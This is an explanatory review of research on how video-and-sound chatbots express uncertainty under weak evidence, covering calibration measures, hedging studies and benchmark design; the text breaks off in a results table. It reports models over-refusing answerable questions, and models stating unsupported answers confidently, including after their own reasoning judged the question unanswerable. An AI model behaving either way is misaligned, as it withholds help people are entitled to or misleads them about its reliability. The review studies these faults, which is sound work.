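# Do video-and-sound chatbots say when they are unsure? Measuring and improving hedges under weak evidence

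## How chatbots take in video and sound, and what a good hedge is

An omni model is an AI model that takes in video, sound and text together and replies in text or speech. Chatbots built on such models let a person point a phone at something, ask about it aloud and get an answer within seconds. Phone cameras and microphones often deliver weak evidence, which is input that supports an answer poorly or not at all because it is missing, degraded, ambiguous or contradictory. A careful reply then either contains a hedge, which is wording that marks the answer as uncertain, or declines to answer. Researchers have begun to measure whether these signs of doubt match how often the models are right.

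A user might film a dim kitchen shelf and ask what the label on one of the jars says. The chatbot might reply "That's ground cumin," "It looks like cumin, but the label is in shadow," or "I can't read it from here." Which reply is best depends on the footage. If the label is legible, the confident answer helps the user and the refusal wastes their time. If only the first few letters are legible, the hedged guess is about right. If the label is unreadable, both replies that name cumin are guesses, though the hedged one warns the user. Anyone judging the reply therefore has to know first how much of the footage reached the model, and then what answer the footage supported.

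### From camera and microphone to language model

A language model works on vectors, lists of numbers that ordinarily stand for pieces of text. To let it answer questions about a recording, engineers add encoders, neural networks that convert pictures or sound into vectors of the same kind. For video, software picks out a few still frames, and the video encoder divides each frame into small patches and computes vectors from them. The audio encoder usually starts from a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, and outputs a series of vectors that each cover a fraction of a second. The language model receives these vectors, along with those for any typed text, as one long sequence and generates its reply piece by piece.

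The prevalent approach, according to a survey of large general-purpose models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), is to put features from the different inputs into one shared space, where the model can combine them. It does this through self-attention, in which each element of the sequence collects information from the others, giving some more weight than others. For example, when the question contains the word "label", the model can draw on the patches that show the label. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni uses this approach. In *OmniVChat*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) further trained the component that consists of a video encoder, an audio encoder and a text decoder, which is the language model that writes the reply.

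He et al. studied native audio-visual dialogue, in which the user speaks the question in the same recording that holds the evidence, rather than typing it. Background noise, such as in a busy kitchen, therefore degrades the question as well as the evidence, and the model can misunderstand what the user asked before it tries to answer.

The older arrangement is a speech-recognition cascade, which first transcribes the sound and then gives the transcript to a text model. It is practical, and He and colleagues report that models still tend to depend on it. They also list its drawbacks: added delay and computation, possible transcription errors, and the loss of subtle prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and the emotion in a voice.

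A cascade also makes hedging harder because the transcript can hide that the audio was unclear. If a user mumbles a number that could be "fifteen" or "fifty" and the recogniser picks "fifty", the text model receives only that word, and nothing in its input indicates that it should hedge. A recogniser can pass along a confidence score for each word, but a plain transcript leaves it out. In an omni model, the unclear sound reaches the component that writes the answer, though that component may not use it. An advantage of the cascade is that an engineer can read the transcript afterwards and see where the error occurred.

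### Where evidence gets lost

A model that takes video directly may still not receive everything the camera recorded. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, and processing them all takes a lot of computation. A system that samples one frame per second keeps only ten. If the user sweeps the phone along the shelf and the label faces the lens for half a second, that moment can fall between two samples. The model then receives no image of the label, and nothing in the ten frames shows that the camera recorded a legible one. Some systems attach timestamps, which show how far apart the frames are but not what happened between them.

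Many systems also lose resolution because they shrink large images before encoding them. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide is shrunk to 480, letters on the jar that were 24 pixels tall become 6 pixels tall, and "cumin" starts to look like other short words. The user still sees a sharp label on the phone's screen.

Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, processes sound in 30-second windows, and a number of later audio models reuse its encoder. When a recording is longer than the window, a system of this type can drop the rest, which leaves it with no evidence for answering a question about the end of a two-minute voice memo. It can also cut the recording into pieces, but this may split a word or sentence between two pieces.

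These losses make hedges harder to judge, because "the evidence" can mean the whole recording or only the part that reached the model. A model that replies "I can't read it" about a shrunken frame is right about its input, but a user who can read the text in the original recording can reasonably complain. A confident answer about a frame that the sampler skipped is a guess, however good the video was. Users care about the recording, but a developer who wants to fix the fault needs to check both, since more frames or a higher resolution may help more than changing the model's wording.

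### Four kinds of weak evidence

Weak evidence comes in four kinds, and they call for different replies.

- Missing: the thing in question never reached the model. The jar faces the wall, or its label fell between two frames.
- Degraded: the thing is there, but in poor condition. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, has an example in which a user holds a printed page up to the camera and glare hides the text.
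- Ambiguous: the input is clear and fits more than one answer. A crisp recording of a bang in the next room suits a slammed door and a dropped box equally well.
- Contradictory: two parts of the input disagree. The picture shows a smoke alarm with its light off while the sound contains an alarm's beep.

Missing evidence is easy to confuse with evidence of absence. Suppose a user asks about a mug on a table, and the camera shows no mug. If the whole table is visible, the right reply is that there is no mug on it, but if only half is visible, the right reply is that no mug is in view. The benchmark by He and colleagues includes questions about absent objects because a model that describes the pattern on a mug that isn't there has made the pattern up.

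When evidence conflicts, a hedge fits if the conflicting parts are about equally trustworthy. In the alarm example, a useful hedge says that the light looks off but something is beeping. He et al. also test cases in which the picture visibly refutes the user's claim, and there the model should correct the user instead of hedging.

All four kinds concern what the model perceived. Even when a model perceives everything correctly, it can be unsure about facts or reasoning. If the jar clearly reads "asafoetida" and the user asks whether the spice is safe for a dog, any uncertainty comes from what the model learned about spices and dogs. One dialogue in *OmniVChat* shows how doubt can come from reasoning. A user films a selfie while walking down an office corridor and asks whether the meeting room on their left is open or closed. In the image, the door on the right is closed and the door on the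 left is open. Because the camera faces the user, the user's left is the image's right, so the correct answer is "closed". A model can perceive both doors correctly and still be wrong, either by answering "open" or by replying that the video doesn't show the answer.

The distinction between unclear input and missing knowledge matters because they have different remedies. Better light can make a dark label readable, but it won't fill a gap in veterinary knowledge, so "I'm not sure" doesn't help the user decide what to do next unless it comes with a reason. The two risks also compound. If a model reads labels correctly nine times in ten and gets the fact about the spice right eight times in ten, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, an answer that needs both will be right only about seven times in ten. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec listed five causes of uncertainty, including outdated information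 and unclear user intent. It had no separate category for bad pictures or noisy recordings. The closest was a general one for insufficient information, though the document's examples did cover camera problems.

### What makes a hedge good

A hedge lowers the reader's trust in an answer without withdrawing it. Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. Over-refusal is declining to answer when the evidence does settle the question, such as replying "I can't read it from here" about a label in plain view.

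Two further terms describe how confidence behaves over many answers. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. (The formulas come with the scoring of tests.)

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot reads 100 jar labels and gets 70 right. If it gives every answer 70 percent confidence, its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination, because the user can't tell which 30 jars to check. If it instead gives every right answer 95 percent and every wrong one 90 percent, its discrimination is perfect, because a user who knew the pattern could pick out every mistake. But it is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 93.5 percent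 against an accuracy of 70 percent. This overconfidence is the easier fault to repair, because a developer can rescale the numbers, while rescaling can't distinguish answers that all have the same confidence.

Hedging on everything is therefore a failure, even though it looks modest. A chatbot that begins every reply with "it looks like" has the same problem as the one that always reports 70 percent. The phrase may match the chatbot's accuracy on average, but it doesn't help the user judge the answer about this particular jar, and people will learn to skip it, even when it matters. Abstaining on everything is worse, because it avoids all errors but gives the user no help with the dark shelf.

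Two models can also be equally unsure of the correct answer but distribute the rest of their probability differently. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question with answers A to D and an "I don't know" option, where C is correct. One model puts 40 percent of its probability on C, 31 on A, 27 on B and 1 each on D and "I don't know". Another also puts 40 percent on C, but 39 on "I don't know", 15 on A, 5 on B and 1 on D. A score based only on the correct answer rates the two models equally. But the first model puts nearly all of its remaining probability on wrong answers, while the second puts most of it on abstaining, which is much safer when the question is about a medicine label.

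### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they want their models to handle uncertainty. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes a right answer less good and a wrong answer less bad. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it doesn't settle how likely a guess must be to be right before it is worth making. OpenAI's rule of thumb was for a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit as the doubt or the possible harm grows.

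One example in that version resembles the dim shelf. A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI's preferred reply mentions that the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. Replying only "I can't answer that" counts as a violation, and so does a reply that begins "It looks like ibuprofen", even though it contains a hedge. With medicine at stake, hedging a guess was not enough. For the page with glare, the preferred reply names the glare and asks the user to tilt the page or read it aloud, while saying only that the model can't see the page is a violation. By that standard, a good answer about the jar would say "I can't read it from here" and ask for more light.

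OpenAI also wanted its models to express doubt in everyday words such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to give percentages only if the user or developer asked for them. A test that asks for a number therefore measures something that ordinary users would seldom see. The rules on uncertainty were guidelines, the lowest level of authority in the document. A developer or user can override guidelines even implicitly, so two products built on the same model may hedge quite differently.

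According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision of August 18, 2026 has since added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values. One of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The same revision removed much of the detailed style guidance, so the advice on particular phrases is best read as OpenAI's position in 2025. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, but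 he was assessing the whole document rather than its treatment of doubt.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should be "calibrated", acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. This rules out both bluffing and needless hedging. *Claude's Constitution* rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. It also treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. Finally, it says that Claude's final reply should be continuous with the reasoning Claude writes out beforehand. If that reasoning concludes that a label is unreadable, a reply that confidently names the product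 would break this rule.

Both documents set targets. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always meet theirs. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the October revision, quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

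## Reading a model's confidence from its reply

To check whether a model meets these targets, a tester needs to know how confident it is in each answer. The tester can use stated confidence, which is the certainty expressed in the reply, in words or as a number. The tester can also compute internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. Researchers developed measures of both on text models, mostly with trivia and exam questions, and most of the evidence still comes from text models. The methods also apply to omni models, which likewise write their answers piece by piece.

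### Asking for a number

A tester can add "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" to the question. This adds a few words to the reply and works with any chatbot, even one whose maker keeps its internals private.

Early results were mixed. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained a model to state its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that prompting alone could produce well-calibrated confidence numbers for short factual answers. But Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models' stated confidence was too high, especially on harder tasks, and less accurate than confidence taken from inside the model. Asking the model to reason step by step helped.

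More recent tests of small models support the concern about hard tasks. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, the models got 16 to 29 percent right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than that. On easier tests, stated confidence was often calibrated about as well as internal confidence measures, or better. This is a problem when evidence is weak, because stated confidence was least accurate where the models were most often wrong.

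Some replies also contain no number. After one rewording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence level in only 0.2 percent of its replies to a sentiment test, though most other wordings worked much better. A tester who drops the unreadable replies and averages the rest may not notice how few remain.

### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. With multiple-choice questions, a tester can read the model's confidence directly from these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They looked up the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For example, suppose C has a probability of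 0.40, the other three letters share 0.20, and the remaining 0.40 belongs to other tokens, such as "The". C's rescaled probability is then 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

Rescaling can change how well calibrated a model appears. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed expected calibration error (ECE) with and without rescaling. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The two versions differed by 0.15 on average. In the most extreme case, again Mistral-7B on the sentiment test, the error was 0.89 without rescaling and 0.07 with it. Papers report both versions as ECE.

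Reading token probabilities adds almost no computation, but commercial services often hide them. They are also harder to interpret in free-form replies, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Cumin", "ground cumin" and "the label reads cumin" split the probability between them, so each can look unlikely even when the model is certain the spice is cumin.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called P(True). The tester first collects an answer, then shows the model the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence level is the probability of "true", rescaled against that of "false". This takes a second request, and the tester still needs access to probabilities, or has to ask the true-or-false question many times and count how often the model says "true".

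P(True) works well with some models and hardly at all with others. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues measured 0.78 for GPT-4o mini on trivia. They chose questions that covered the whole range of confidence evenly, which may have made right and wrong answers easier to separate than in an ordinary mix. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured only 0.49 to 0.56 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on three sets of factual questions. Anyone who plans to use P(True) on an omni model should first test it on questions with known answers.

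### Sampling repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question, it is probably guessing. Semantic entropy measures how much these repeated answers differ in meaning, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented the method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*.

Suppose a tester asks ten times what the jar on the dim shelf contains, with some randomness switched on. Seven replies name cumin in various wordings, two name turmeric and one names curry powder. A second model compares the replies in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The groups then have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

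H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

Ten replies that all meant cumin would give 0, and ten replies that each named a different spice would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The replies must be grouped by meaning, because if the tester compared wordings and no two replies used exactly the same words, the result would be 2.30 even if every reply meant cumin.

Semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers fairly well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for it over 30 combinations of model and task, and puts most confidence methods between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At those levels, the confidence scores of right and wrong answers still overlap a lot. In an example from the same paper, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent means discarding more than half of the right answers.

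Generating ten answers takes about ten times the computation of generating one, and comparing them adds more. This makes the method hard to use in a live conversation, though it matters less in a test. More seriously, the method misses consistent mistakes. If shrinking the frame makes "cumin" look like "cloves" every time, the model will answer "cloves" all ten times and the entropy will be 0. The method can also overstate uncertainty on open requests. Ten descriptions of a kitchen can all differ in meaning because they mention different things, even when the model isn't unsure about any of them.

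### Recording abstention

A tester can also record whether the model declines to answer. This takes little effort, but the result depends heavily on how the test poses the question.

For *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 300 pictures of impossible objects, hybrids of animals and machines, and fictional characters, and wrote five questions about each picture that have no true answer. For a picture of a robotic horse, one question is what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The prompt told models to return the number 5 if they judged that a question had no certain answer. Saadat and colleagues chose this marker because, in early trials, models often noted in their reasoning that a question was unanswerable but still answered it confidently.

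The same model can look overconfident or cautious depending on whether the test is multiple choice. On the pictures of fictional characters, GPT-4.1 abstained on 14 percent of questions when the prompt listed four answer options, all of them wrong, and on 79 percent when it listed none. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 15 to 61 percent, and GPT-4o from 57 to 89 percent.

An abstention rate means little unless the tester also measures over-refusal. Without answer options, LLaVA, a small open model, had the highest abstention rate, at more than 95 percent, on questions that could not be answered from the picture. But it also abstained on 97 percent of 1,000 ordinary questions that could be.

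VisionTrap is also more a test of false premises than of weak evidence. The pictures are clear, and some questions, such as how Zeus generates electricity, arguably have answers within the story. Saadat and colleagues list "The premise of the question is nonsensical" among the justifications given by models that failed to abstain, though many users would be happy with that reply.

### Turning hedges into numbers

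Most replies neither decline to answer nor contain a percentage, so the tester has to interpret the wording. The crudest way is to count words, as Saadat and colleagues did with the one-line justifications that models gave on VisionTrap. They found 2,033 uses of "is", 739 of "are" and 142 of "shows", compared with 222 of "suggests", 166 of "could" and 123 of "likely", and concluded that the models sounded too certain.

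The word count is weak evidence for that conclusion. "Is" and "are" also appear in replies such as "the answer is unknown", and without them the hedging words are more common than the one remaining assertive word. The models' low abstention rates suggest that they may well have been overconfident, but a word count can't show this.

Tao and colleagues instead asked people what hedged sentences meant to them. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certain down to refusing to reply, and sampled 10,000 sentences from the answers. Five paid raters scored each sentence from 0 to 100. Tao and colleagues used the scores from the raters who had followed the instructions most carefully to set a normal range for each level, one standard deviation either side of the average, and discarded every rating outside it. That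 left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three became the test set.

They then trained a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, to predict a sentence's average rating. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a score. The small model also runs locally and scored a whole benchmark in just over a second, while GPT-5 needed more than ten minutes.

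Those 7 points make the method look better than it is, because the filter had removed three-quarters of the ratings and with them much of the disagreement between readers. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that people read hedges very differently, and they consider both 30 and 70 percent reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". A mapper that returns 50 percent may therefore match the average reading but not how most people read the sentence.

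The sentences came from trivia answers, with hedges such as "if I recall correctly". An omni model might say "the label is in shadow", which gives a reason for doubt without any of the usual words for it. Anyone testing such a model would also need to check by hand how the mapper scores remarks like this.

Tao and colleagues used the mapper to compare hedges with the other methods. The table gives AUROC for some of the models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Abstentions counted as zero confidence.

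| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Number on request | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

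Without an instruction, most of these models' hedges were almost no use for judging which answers were right. Sampling was the most dependable method where Tao and colleagues reported it. Whether words or numbers worked better depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 did very well with hedges and no better than chance with numbers, while GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. A tester who tries only one format could easily conclude that either model is unable to express its confidence usefully. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's hedges and numbers both improved when it reasoned for longer.

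*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares answer formats on puzzles where logic settles how sure the model should be. For example, if a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and it isn't in the white one, then it might be in the blue one. On 300 puzzles where the answer was uncertain, the small model Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it answered in words, 27 percent when the prompt offered "I don't know", and 80 percent when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On 150 puzzles with a definite answer, it expressed certainty every time, as it should have.

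The 80 percent is striking because the scoring was lenient, with even a 4 counting as uncertain. But the three formats differed in more than how the model expressed its doubt. In the numeric version, the model had to give a rating without first writing the answer it was rating. In the verbal version, the tester had already written the start of the sentence ("The stamp"), so the model only had to choose between words like "is" and "might". The test also used only one small model, with its reasoning mode off. The result is a good reason to distrust numbers from small models, but the exact percentages would probably change with a different prompt.

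### Whether hedges match the model's own variability

Faithfulness measures how well the wording of a reply matches the model's own internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right, whereas calibration compares confidence with the truth. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined faithfulness using two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the answer from the reply alone. Confidence is the share of 20 new answers to the same question that don't contradict the original answer. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the two, averaged over the claims in the reply.

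Suppose a model replies "That's ground cumin", which readers take as 95 percent certain, and 8 of the 20 fresh answers name another spice. The model's confidence is then 0.60, the gap is 0.35 and faithfulness is 0.65. If the model had replied "It looks like cumin" and readers took that as 65 percent certain, faithfulness would be 0.95. Faithfulness drops by the size of the gap, whether the reply sounds too sure or too unsure.

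Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on factual questions. To compare models fairly, they gave each level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. When the prompt asked them to hedge if unsure, most scores hardly moved, and the best was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets. The models did hedge more, but they often misplaced their hedges, hedging some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stating others that changed from one attempt to the next.

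Later studies found the same fault in newer models. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, report that it affects even strong ones. *MetaFaith* (2025), which covered a wider range of models and tasks, found poor faithfulness throughout but raised it by up to 61 percent with better prompts. Yona and colleagues were less hopeful about prompting, but Tao and colleagues also got gains from a plain instruction to hedge.

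A model might use hedges consistently, even if not as people do. If its "perhaps" always went with 80 percent confidence, for example, a developer could translate it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of text questions. For each hedge, the study averaged a model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from a different one.

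Most models kept their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orderings was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when they left "no hedge" out. Whether the model hedged at all was fairly informative, but its choice between "probably" and "possibly" was much less so. Prompts of the *MetaFaith* kind didn't fix this. With these prompts, the differences in confidence between hedges got smaller on the four models that Liu and Cohan retested.

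A developer who wants to translate an omni model's hedges into confidence levels should therefore expect to do so separately for each kind of weak evidence, such as dark video or noisy speech. Recording only whether the model hedged may work better.

Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee a useful warning, which matters a great deal with cameras. A model that misreads "cumin" as "cloves" every time and states it without hedging is perfectly faithful. The user gets a useful warning only if the weak evidence lowers the model's internal confidence and the reply faithfully reflects that doubt.

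### How people read and act on hedges

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much readers rely on an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on a trivia answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 96 percent for "I am certain it's", 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". "I'm not sure" was also the hedge that chat models produced most often. If readers treat it almost as a refusal, they will disregard correct answers when a model uses it for mild doubt.

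In a longer reply, though, the same words have much less effect. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions, and in some groups a random half of the replies began with a hedge. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and raised the accuracy of people's own answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

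People agreed with the AI about three-quarters of the time even in the group that saw "I'm not sure". One likely reason is that a full explanation with links followed the hedge, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested short phrases. People without the AI did best, with 74.2 percent of their answers right. When the AI was wrong, only 33 percent of people who saw no hedges got the answer right, compared with 65 percent of those without the AI. In the group that saw first-person hedges, 52 percent got the answer right when the AI's wrong reply included a hedge.

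The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to whether the AI was right. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so doubting it was a good policy. With a more accurate system, random hedges would help less and could do harm. Kim and colleagues saw a hint of this harm, as the first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence its explanations convey to readers. People saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The three models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting mistakes.

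When Steyvers and colleagues had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", readers adjusted their estimates of the answer's accuracy in the right direction. When the researchers kept only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, those estimates came closer to the truth. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because most readers lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Someone who films a jar and doubts the model's answer can often pick up the jar and read the label.

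Omni models may also answer aloud. Tao and colleagues point out that intonation, pitch and hesitation signal confidence in speech, and that current methods mostly fail to capture them. A test that scores only the transcript would give "it's probably cumin" the same score whether the voice sounded doubtful or certain.

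## Building the test and scoring the replies

Most video and audio tests consist of questions that can be answered from the recording, so they can't show what a model does when the evidence is missing or incomplete. A test of hedging also needs questions that can be answered only partly from the recording, or not at all, and a scoring method that gives the model credit for noticing this.

### Matched pairs

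A matched pair is two test items that differ only in whether the evidence settles the question, such as the same jar filmed with its label facing the camera and then facing the wall. Matched pairs let testers tell whether a chatbot is responding to weak evidence or to the subject of the question. If a tester instead showed a chatbot 100 legible jar labels and 100 foggy street scenes, and it abstained only on the streets, it might have responded to the fog, or it might abstain on any question about streets.

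*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a physics simulator to build 1,404 pairs of video questions. In some pairs, one video shows the whole event and the other hides the outcome behind an opaque wall. In others, the second video stops before a chaotic motion, such as a tumbling die, has ended. In a third group, the video stays the same but the question changes to one without an answer, such as how much the colour red weighs. The simulator computes the true outcome, so nobody has to label it by hand, and models can't have been trained on the videos.

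Even simulated pairs need checking. When Pramono and colleagues went through their original 226 wall pairs by hand, they found only 147 different clips in the answerable half, and some questions that didn't match their clips. They corrected 22 pairs and discarded 24. When they reran the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Qwen3-VL Instruct as the best performer when models weren't instructed to abstain, although the companies may also have updated their models between runs.

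Paired videos can also give away which questions are unanswerable. For example, if a wall appears only in the unanswerable videos, a model can score well by abstaining whenever there is a wall. A tester can prevent this by adding answerable videos in which the wall hides something irrelevant to the question.

The same design can isolate other causes. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked the same 214 questions about human and synthetic readings of the same passages. They found that synthetic speech had reversed one of their conclusions.

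Pairs also allow stricter scoring. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on making models abstain, reports "dual accuracy" on MM-UPD, a set of paired picture questions. A pair counts only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model that gets 70 percent of each half right can have a dual accuracy from 40 to 70 percent, depending on how often it gets both questions in a pair right.

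### Graded damage

Real footage often worsens gradually, so testers also damage the same item at several strengths. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) applied six kinds of damage to 100 photos of food, each at three levels. The six kinds were low light, compression, motion blur, glare, tilting and loss of resolution. For low light, the levels were 50, 30 and 15 percent of the original brightness, with some noise added.

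The small model Qwen2-VL-2B named 99 percent of the original dishes correctly from four options. As the images got darker, its accuracy went from 99 to 92 to 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. With the other five kinds of damage, it stayed at 87 percent or higher even at the strongest level, so a label like "level 3" doesn't show how hard an image is for the model. Nearly all of the fall in the darkened images happened between two neighbouring levels, so the test can't show whether the model's confidence started to drop in between. A tester should run a pilot and choose levels at which accuracy falls gradually.

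A tester can degrade the sound by mixing in noise at fixed signal-to-noise ratios. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal. Masking (blacking out part of the picture or muting part of the sound) is harder to divide into levels of difficulty, because the position matters as much as the amount. For example, muting half of a voice memo doesn't remove the answer if it is in the other half.

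Artificial damage can also be easier to notice than a natural gap. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared blank videos with ordinary ones that lacked the answer. With no instruction about abstaining, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 73 percent of the questions about blank videos but only 40 percent about ordinary ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 43 and 27 percent. A test that used only blank videos would make both models look more careful than they are in normal use.

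### How plain accuracy rewards a lucky guess

Missing frames are among the most realistic kinds of damage because chatbots often receive only a sample of a video's frames. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *VirtueBench*. They ran an earlier test with 64 frames per video, and in one case the frame with the answer was not included. Qwen2.5-VL-72B replied that it couldn't tell and was marked wrong, while LLaVA-Video-72B guessed correctly and got the point.

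Under this kind of scoring, guessing is always the better policy. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c).

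If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. If it loses 3 points, the chance must be above 75 percent. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes doesn't set this threshold, so anyone who writes a scoring rule has to choose one.

*VirtueBench*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, avoids the problem by relabelling each question to match the frames the model receives. Yu and colleagues sampled videos at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 frames. If a version lacked the evidence needed to answer, the correct reply became that the video doesn't provide enough information. The test has 1,328 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct replies from five of the 25 models at 64 frames.

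| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 40.8 | 1.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.1 | 80.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5-chat | 61.7 | 19.8 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 71.0 | 55.4 |
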